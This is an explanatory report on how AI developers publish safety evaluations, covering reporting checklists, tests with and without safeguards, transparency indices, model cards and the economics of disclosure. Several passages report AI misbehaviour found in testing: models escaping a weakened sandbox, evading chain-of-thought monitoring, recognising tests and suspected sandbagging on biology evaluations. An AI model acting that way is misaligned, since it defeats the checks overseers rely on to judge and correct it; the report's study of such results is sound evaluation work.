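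All three reports failed to satisfy the same seven items, not even partially. The most notable omissions were example questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported results from 33 private questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

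Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought to include the missing information, or may have worried about helping attackers, revealing commercially valuable methods, or letting test questions leak into future training data. The companies did not give these reasons themselves, so they are outsiders' guesses. To address such worries, Reed and colleagues propose that developers could publish one question with the pathogen's name removed, or show their elicitation methods to an independent party that could vouch for them publicly.

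Developers may find it harder to state in advance what would change their minds, since they often weigh many results together. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which the developer could later revise. Anthropic already published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but readers could not see how it would combine them. More than a year later, Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about biology and cybersecurity in the company's Mythos 5.2 card.

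The study is small and covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. Its three authors also helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. The study's totals are weak evidence about reporting in 2026, but the o3 example doesn't depend on the scoring.

### Results with and without safeguards

STREAM asks developers to state which safeguards were active during a test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test the model with and without safeguards and report both results.

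Pre-mitigation results estimate how much harm someone could do after getting past a model's safeguards. An attacker might get past them with a jailbreak, by retraining the model through a service that lets customers adjust it, or by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The test requires a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Developers may have to build this version specially, because they often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time.

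Post-mitigation results show how the safeguards perform in the product. They can't rule out successful attacks, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. They also can't show what would happen if the safeguards failed, because a model that refuses all dangerous questions may or may not be able to answer them.

The two results together give four combinations, and Bowen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from each.

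| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Release is probably safe, even of the weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but improve the safeguards before building a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Offer the model only as a controlled service, and protect the weights |
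| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

A comparison of developers' documents from 2024 and early 2025 found that companies rarely reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. OpenAI reported both for o1, giving scores and describing its methods. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without specifying how often they refused, and published no post-mitigation results. Google reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, and wrote that it refused more often than earlier models without giving the rate. Meta wrote that it had found no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users of Llama 3.1, but did not make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba published a basic post-mitigation test for Qwen, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation at all. The companies may have run tests that they did not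 report in these documents.

The authors then tried the approach on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. Their shorter account, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), describes the thresholds they used, 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, as arbitrary.

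GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with at most 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55% and 45% on chemistry, and also complied with at most 15%. With 39 requests, a rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%, so the difference between GPT-4o and the others is unlikely to be chance. The chemistry scores alone would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky. If the accuracy threshold were 80% instead, all four models might be acceptable to release, but GPT-4o's safeguards would still need work before OpenAI built a more capable model.

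One objection is that if a developer can show that a model has no dangerous capabilities, it can justify release without also showing that the model refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that weak safeguards on a harmless model are a warning about the next model. That is a good reason to run both tests, but a weaker reason to delay the release of a harmless model. A second objection is that a version built without refusals would be a valuable target for thieves. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this, but they don't test the claim.

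Their proposal would require a company, at a minimum, to state publicly whether a model had crossed each capability threshold, and to give government bodies the detailed results where publishing them would be dangerous. This would protect sensitive information, but readers would not learn how many tasks the evaluation included or how close the model came to the threshold.

### The tested model and the product in use

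Even a full set of results may describe a different product from the one customers use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Fable uses classifiers, separate programs that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that older models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A reader would need to know how reliably the classifier catches requests for exploits and how Opus 4.8 responds to them to predict what a Fable user who asks for one will receive.

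Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The sample is large enough that the 95% interval around 89.6% is about 1.5 percentage points either way. But Anthropic disabled Opus 5.5's safeguards for this comparison, so 81.3% measures the model's capability rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

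Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said the safeguards were just as robust. Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers stop fewer harmless requests, or that they miss more of the dangerous ones. Only a test of the safeguards against determined attackers could show which.

Another test measured how often models used credentials or files placed outside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 21% is far too large to be. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping it, so the figures can be used to compare models but not to predict how often a model would escape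 in normal use. The new models also showed more signs of recognizing that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did.

Outside testers may test a different checkpoint from the one released, as METR did with Mythos 5.2. The early version METR tested was better at AI research than the released model, so its findings probably overstate what the product can do in that area. This is a safer error than testing an early version that is weaker than the released model. Readers can allow for either error if the developer states how the two versions differ.

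Testing one version may be enough for some results. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because both used the same underlying model. That inference is reasonable for behavior the model learned in training, but it would be a poor way to estimate how either product responds to a dangerous biology request, which depends mostly on the safeguards.

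Products also change after testing. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic revised its description of the safeguards on using the model to develop other advanced AI models. Under the revised safeguards, certain requests would go to an Opus model instead. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the behaviour of models with the earlier safeguards, which it said was no longer relevant. Readers could learn of the change from the changelog. STREAM has no item for changes after release, so a developer could complete the whole checklist without telling readers that the results describe an earlier version of the product.

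### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Most readers will not search a long system card for the number of attempts behind a score. Two proposals with confusingly similar names are meant to make such details easier to find.

Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, then designed EvalCards, a format for short summaries of one model's evaluations. Each card lists the languages and types of input tested, and puts each score next to its benchmark, its metric and how testers prompted the model. It also has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The researchers also want developers to name a team that will respond when someone challenges a result. STREAM does not include this request.

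The authors used public documents to fill in cards for three models. For OLMo 2, they found only an average safety score across six datasets, which could hide a poor result on any one of them. Qwen3's developers advertised training in 119 languages, but the authors could find evaluations in only 63. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found a reference to an internal safety review but no concrete findings from it.

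The format has its own weaknesses. When the authors could not tell how testers had prompted a model, they put the score under "alternative prompting", so an unknown method looks like a known one. They also wrote "N.A" wherever they found no public information, so a reader can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and didn't publish the result. A developer filling in its own card could say which, but the format doesn't require it.

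*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses software to gather published results into a database, so that developers don't have to fill in another form. The database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each score has a path showing where it came from. For example, the path for a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" shows that the benchmark was MATH-500, the section was advanced maths and the measure was accuracy.

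The software then shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Researchers can see a list of the missing settings. Policymakers and other readers get a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody has documented how testers prompted the model.

Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only 1.8% of all pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. In the 180 pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Among 181 sets of scores from different organisations for the same measure, 51.9% differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

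These numbers reflect only what was entered in the database, which relies partly on leaderboards and volunteers. If a developer disclosed a setting in a long PDF and nobody entered it, the software could count it as missing. The threshold for disagreement also does not account for sampling error. On a test with 20 tasks, a single answer changes the score by five percentage points, so some of the flagged disagreements may be due to chance.

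Neither project has yet shown that its format helps people judge results better. Dhar and colleagues write that the usefulness of EvalCards "remains to be established through empirical validation", and suggest checking whether readers can find a test's conditions and spot unsupported claims. Ghosh and colleagues received generally positive feedback in interviews, and one participant called the amount of time the tool saved "huge". But they interviewed only about a dozen people, whose comments also helped shape the tool, and they have not yet run systematic usability tests.

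## What do developers actually publish?

The largest AI developers publish plenty of test scores but much less about how they ran the tests. Many other developers publish no safety results at all. Researchers have measured the gaps by scoring companies, reading samples of model cards and counting releases. Their totals differ widely because they count different things.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

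The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main general-purpose model, or foundation model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The average was 37 in the first edition, in 2023.

The index has 100 one-point indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. One indicator asks where a company got its public training data. Google listed general types, such as web documents, code and video, and wrote that it gave no further details "for security reasons". Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which shows the company's scoring, records the sources as not disclosed despite Google's stated reason.

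Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model, including data, labour and computing power, and others concern how people use the model after release. A company could publish thorough safety tests and still score badly because it keeps its training data secret, so the total score is a poor guide to how well it reports its evaluations.

The drop from 58 to 40 is also hard to interpret because the researchers revised the indicators for 2025, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024, all 14 companies wrote reports for the researchers, and each revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only seven of the 13 companies sent reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek,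 Midjourney, Mistral and xAI).

The scores of companies that appeared in both years are better evidence of a decline. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Of these, only Mistral and Anthropic didn't send a report in 2025, so missing reports can't explain the other four losses. The new indicators may account for some of the losses. They can't explain why AI21 Labs gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

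IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies.

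Companies that release their models' weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but the open-weight companies' scores were sharply divided. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Anyone can download and test those three companies' models, but doing so does not reveal what tests the companies ran themselves.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report some tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but tend not to describe the methods well enough for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test their models before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

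One of the lead authors, Kevin Klyman, began a role at Google in October 2025. The paper states that the team had finalised the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. The scores predate SB 53, so they can't show whether the law has made developers more open.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

xAI came joint last in the index with 14 points, but it scored about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas*. The Atlas gives much more weight to safety. A quarter of its marks are for safety evaluations and a fifth are for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Training data accounts for 15%. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on when the model refuses requests, how well it resists attacks and whether it could help with serious harm, which are subjects that earn a lot of marks under this scheme.

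The scoring is also automated. Software searches the web for documents about each of 50 models, and three language models then vote on whether the information on each topic is detailed, superficial or absent. The exercise cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it often. But the language models rate only how complete the documentation looks, so a detailed account of a bad test could earn full marks. The paper also describes a scheme with 23 subsections while its table lists 36, so small differences between companies deserve little weight.

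The gaps the study found in safety reporting are large enough to take more seriously. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for tests of deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and 116 of 200 for child safety. Most companies scored below 60% overall.

The researchers also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's architecture, performance measures and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluations and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. The gap is partly unsurprising, because Hugging Face hosts models of all kinds and sizes, and a test for help with cyberattacks matters less for a small image classifier than for a large chatbot.

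Even when developers publish the same information, it can be hard to find. Across the 100 cards and the documents for five leading models, the researchers counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

### Releases by Chinese companies

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The firm found a published safety result for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express. Nine of those 31 (1.1% of all the models reviewed) had a result available by launch, and the other 22 had results only afterwards.

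The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it came from a specific test of a named model. The test could cover harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had evaluated the model for safety did not count.

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases. The companies may have tested some of those models privately, so the figure measures only what they published. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor models, and it covers years when safety reports were less common everywhere.

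The report included no comparable figures for American companies. A fair comparison with the 3.6% would count all of their releases, including small models and minor updates, rather than only the flagship models for which OpenAI and Anthropic write long system cards.

Another SemiAnalysis finding avoids this problem because it concerns only the most advanced models. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework describes similar risks, including models that deceive their evaluators or hide their capabilities. But SemiAnalysis notes that the framework imposes no duties based on what a model can do, and that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users. Chinese developers therefore have little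 legal reason to publish such tests.

### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published long documents about their leading models in late 2026. Gemini 4 Argon has a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report, according to Mowshowitz.

The card alone gives readers little information. Google lists general limitations such as hallucinations, along with occasional slowness and timeouts. It says the results of red teaming, or adversarial testing, "satisfied required launch thresholds", but Mowshowitz's summary of the card doesn't indicate what those thresholds were.

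Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) goes much further. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has sections on outside testing of the misuse risks, on elicitation, on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them. Google concludes that AI is not significantly speeding up its AI research from end to end, though it is automating some parts.

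Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" several thresholds, including those for significant help with major cyberattacks and for biological information that could lead to severe harm. This very cautious wording could describe a model that has almost reached a threshold or one that is still some way below it, so readers need the scores to know which is more likely.

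Mowshowitz found many of the scores hard to use because he could not tell what they meant. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. There could be an innocent reason, perhaps that an older model was never run on a particular test, but readers could not check unless Google gave both comparisons or explained why one was missing.

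The report describes the types of safeguard Google uses, including classifiers and software that monitors the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Mowshowitz wanted more detail and attributed the vagueness to trade secrets. Google said it was publishing more than before because capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

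### OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI reported several unflattering results in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. One was that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers who compare the cards can see the problem getting worse over successive models, which would have been hard for outsiders to discover themselves.

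The card also describes the tests behind OpenAI's rating for AI self-improvement. In one, the model receives code and logs from failed research experiments at OpenAI and must find what caused the failures. In others, it must write faster programs for an OpenAI chip, speed up the training of a small language model, or improve an existing model within a fixed budget. Mowshowitz doubted that these tests gave a full picture, but thought they were good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

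OpenAI published outside results that disagreed with its own. In biology, OpenAI's basic tests showed the new Astra doing slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, and its harder tests showed a small improvement. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts judged the new Astra weak at coming up with ideas for threats. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the new model among the leaders, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

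OpenAI deserves credit for letting readers see these disagreements. If it had published only its own biology scores, the new model would have looked much like the old one. But Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI showed too little curiosity about why some scores fell. He suspects that the model recognised the biology tests and deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. This is an outsider's inference, and chance or a change in what the model refuses to do could also lower a score.

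OpenAI also disclosed unfinished work. It is preparing for a future model to reach its Critical threshold for biology, and is developing four scenarios to help analyse the threats and design safeguards.

### Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card gives more detail about the biology exercise in which teams of specialists worked with the model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 of the 16 in a task about rare earths said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are the participants' own estimates, which are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group working without the model.

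The card also describes the model's mistakes. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of ideas that were minor variations on existing work. These mistakes help explain why the specialists' reports scored poorly for feasibility even though the model saved them so much time.

The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 completed 341 (39%) of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which measures the ability to exploit software flaws. Mowshowitz notes that some of the tasks are impossible, so the model completed a higher but unknown share of the possible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model could not carry out cyber operations entirely by itself with new attack methods, but did not make clear what result would have led it to conclude otherwise.

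Anthropic's case that the model is unlikely to cause harm through misalignment is written as a list of changes since the last assessment. The argument rests on eight main claims, and the card states which of them the new model weakens. Readers can easily see what has changed, but they have to consult earlier documents to judge the whole argument. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic could dismiss a series of small changes one at a time and keep relying on an argument that no longer holds.

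Anthropic concluded in the system card that it had not reached its threshold for AI research, but this was already open to doubt because 32 of 100 versions of the calculation put the speed-up at double or more. The next day, in an update to its S-1, the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, the company acknowledged that it had met the threshold. Someone who read only the system card would have thought that Anthropic had not met it.

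### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". By Google's own account, it had results it had not yet published. Google published the card on April 16, about three weeks after releasing the model.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was six pages long. In it, Google said it would publish a full technical report only once the 2.5 models were generally available, and that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the information about safety evaluations "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

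Google held that a preview needs only a short card, with the details to follow. That would be reasonable if only a few testers had access, but it is harder to defend when the public is already using the model. The technical report was available by late June, when Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) directed readers to it.

Google's reporting has since improved. In November 2025, Google promised more essential information in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) than earlier cards had contained, and it published a separate report on the model's most serious risks. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains, for instance, how staff worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in past cyberattacks, so they could judge how much a model might reduce it. The Argon report followed 11 months later.

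Unlike Google, which delayed its card, OpenAI decided in April 2025 not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 at all, saying it was "not a frontier model". Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which safety tests OpenAI had run. OpenAI's reason holds if GPT-4.1 is compared with the best models of 2025. But the White House commitments used GPT-4 as one of their points of comparison, and its successor GPT-4.1 probably qualified by that standard. SB 53 avoids this dispute by using a computing threshold to define frontier models.

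The following month, OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' results on tests of harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the page as a response to claims that the company wasn't taking safety seriously. OpenAI said that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub would let it keep sharing results afterward.

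xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but dated its model card August 20, about six weeks later. The dates alone don't show whether xAI tested the model late or only wrote up the results late. The delay mattered because of what the card contained. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and called this its area of highest concern. People had been using the model for weeks by then.

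xAI states unusually clearly in the card that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and cites the strong international controls that already exist on such weapons. Readers can disagree with the reasoning, but they know that xAI did not run the tests. The card also describes a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that provided extra protection "as of this writing", so people who used Grok 4 in July may have had weaker protections than the card describes.

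Two months after releasing Grok 4, xAI published the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which says the company evaluated Grok 4 Fast before release, on a checkpoint close to the final version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Grok 4.20 can run as one agent or as several working together, but xAI did most of its tests with one, so the results may not reliably predict how a group of agents would behave.

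Gradual releases make it harder to tell when a model card is late. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The model card is dated October 13, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety. If the defenders were using Argon to protect their own systems and not mainly to evaluate it, Google's duty to publish a report under SB 53 could have begun in September. But October 13 may be the date of an update, so Google may have published an earlier version.

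### Changes after release

OpenAI now collects its documents on a website called the Deployment Safety Hub. It often reports changes to a model by adding a new document and leaving the original card in place. For example, on October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in emotional distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with this work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days after the update, on October 27, reported that it reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%.

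SB 53 was not yet in force. For a similar update today, OpenAI's obligation to publish a report by the day it deployed the new version would depend largely on the definition in its own framework.

The hub's front page, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate October 29 addendum to Luna's system card. A reader needs the original card and both of these documents for the full record on Luna. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, so a reader looking for a Terra system card might conclude that there isn't one.

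A card can also change before a model's full release. OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 preview opened with the five most important things to know about the model's safety. By the full release, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* listed six. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI edited a passage about AI self-improvement on the day it launched GPT-6.2. In his paraphrase, OpenAI first said that something was coming, then said only that it might happen someday.

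Google updates its model cards in place, sometimes with a note. When it released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it added a footnote to the existing card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* now used "Preview" for the May version and "Experimental" for the March version, which it had previously called "Preview". A result quoted in April for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was therefore for the model that the card later called "Experimental".

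Google also relies on older cards for some of the information in newer ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for more about the model's limitations. Its section on acceptable use also refers to Gemini 3.7 Flash, apparently because Google copied the text from the older card without changing it. The link avoids repetition if the two models have the same limitations, but readers have to trust that Google checked that they do.

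Anthropic's changelogs let readers follow corrections without comparing two copies of a card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives only one date for each card, which may be the date of publication or of the latest update. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, so someone checking whether Google published on time could wrongly conclude that the card first appeared three months after the model, rather than three weeks.

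## Why would a company publish results that it could keep to itself?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers will disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it, because buyers will take silence as bad news. AI developers and their customers meet only some of the conditions this argument depends on. The unmet conditions help explain which results developers publish and which they withhold.

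### Why buyers should distrust silence

Suppose many sellers offer products whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, buyers expect the average and pay 50 for every product. A seller with a quality of 90 can then prove it and charge 90, and every other seller above 50 can gain in the same way. Once they do, buyers realise that the sellers who haven't disclosed are all below 50, so they pay them only 25. Sellers above 25 now have a reason to disclose, which lowers the price for the rest to 12.5, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

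If what economists call unravelling worked perfectly for AI, customers would assume the worst about any developer that published no safety results, so nearly all developers would publish. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, points out that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. It lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, including that disclosure costs nothing, sellers know their own quality, quality has only one dimension and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

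### When disclosure has a cost

Boyan Jovanovic worked out in 1982 what happens when sellers have to pay to disclose. Suppose it costs 10. A seller of quality q who discloses is left with q − 10. Let t be the quality at which a seller does equally well either way. Everyone below t stays silent, so the average quality of the silent sellers is t/2, and buyers pay them that much. For the seller at t:

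t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Sellers below 20 therefore stay silent and receive 10 each. Buyers estimate the average correctly but can't tell a 19 from a 2. The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, so a cost of 25 would keep half the sellers silent. Robert Verrecchia found a similar threshold in 1983 for managers whose disclosures could damage their own company.

This fits AI well, since publishing may take up staff time, help rivals or bring the developer bad headlines. Jovanovic also concluded that if cost is the only reason not to disclose, a law requiring disclosure makes society worse off. That conclusion is harder to apply to AI because disclosure in his model affects only buyers and sellers, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer.

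### When buyers don't know who has run the test

Companies also keep quiet about information that would change their share price but not their future earnings. One explanation in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information to disclose.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the sellers, chosen at random, have no test result and can't prove that they have none. Out of every 100 sellers, 50 are untested, with an average quality of 50. They have to stay silent. Of the 50 who have a result, those below t also stay silent. There are t/2 of them, and their average quality is also t/2. Buyers pay all the silent sellers their average quality, and a tested seller at t does equally well either way:

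(50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2) = t

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. A tested seller with a quality of 30 can stay silent like the untested ones and receive about 41. About 71 of the 100 sellers are silent, and 21 of those are withholding a result.

AI customers are often in the same position as these buyers when a system card has no result on a subject. In the model, the threshold would fall from 41 to about 24 if only 10% of sellers had no result. This suggests a fairly easy remedy, which is to require developers to list the tests they have run, even without the scores. They would then find it harder to pass off a bad result as a missing one. xAI gave readers some of this information when it wrote that it does not test for radiological or nuclear capabilities.

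In Dye's model, companies don't control whether they have a result, but AI developers choose which tests to run. Dranove and Jin describe later work showing that sellers who must disclose whatever they find may investigate less. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. SB 53 creates a similar incentive because large developers have to summarise only the assessments they conducted under their own frameworks.

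### Where AI differs from the models

Both thresholds assume that buyers reason correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If half the buyers in the earlier example thought a silent seller was average, sellers below 33 would stay silent even if disclosure were free and every seller had a test result. AI customers seldom get useful feedback, since a company that picks a model with no published biology tests will probably never learn how the model would have scored.

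Whether a result is good also depends on who reads it. A high score on a hacking test can worry a regulator but help sell the model to a security firm. Evidence that a model deceives its users does not help sell the model, so developers have less commercial reason to publish it. The *AI Transparency Atlas* found gaps in reporting on deceptive behaviour, which fits this pattern, although tests for deception are also newer and harder to design.

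Unravelling also requires buyers who will pay for better quality. A bank will pay more for a model that is less likely to leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of a pandemic, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Market pressure should therefore push companies harder to publish results on reliability than results on catastrophic risk, which are the ones governments most want to see.

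Even a company with a good result may hesitate to publish it, because people will then expect it to publish the next one. OpenAI could have avoided the unflattering comparison on monitoring between GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessors if it had never published the earlier results.

### What happened when hospitals had to disclose

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that showed how often heart surgery patients died at particular hospitals and under particular surgeons. David Dranove and three other economists studied the effects in 2003. They compared heart patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, using national records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

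The economists found that the report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but also led surgeons and hospitals to favour healthier patients for surgery. The states had adjusted the death rates for how ill patients were, but doctors could see differences that the statistics did not include. Spending rose and patients' health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. The economists concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Dranove and Jin cite the study as a possible case of sellers raising their reported quality in ways that hurt consumers.

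An AI developer could make its results look better by choosing an easier test, much as a surgeon could by turning away difficult patients. OpenAI's o3 and o1 got the same score on one version of a virology test, and only a harder version showed that o3 was better. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the easier version to hide the difference, but a law that requires results and lets developers choose the test would reward a company that did. The comparison with surgery is loose, and the study covers only the first few years of the report cards, but the risk is still a good reason to specify the test as well as the duty to report.

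### What developers gain by publishing

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is an internal group whose job includes publicising the risks it finds. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the team had about 15 researchers in 2025 and belonged to the company's policy division, while similar teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were closer to research and security. One member, Keane Lucas, told a hacker convention that Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests. He also showed its failures, such as making up "flags", the codes that competitors must steal to prove they have broken in.

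Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran the policy division, told Goldman that the team exists to create better public information about AI risks and to encourage others to work on them. He expected this to lead eventually to a much larger market for AI, but said the main purpose was "generating safety insights rather than product ones". In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, said that sharing the company's safety standards puts pressure on other labs to improve, which he called a "race to the top".

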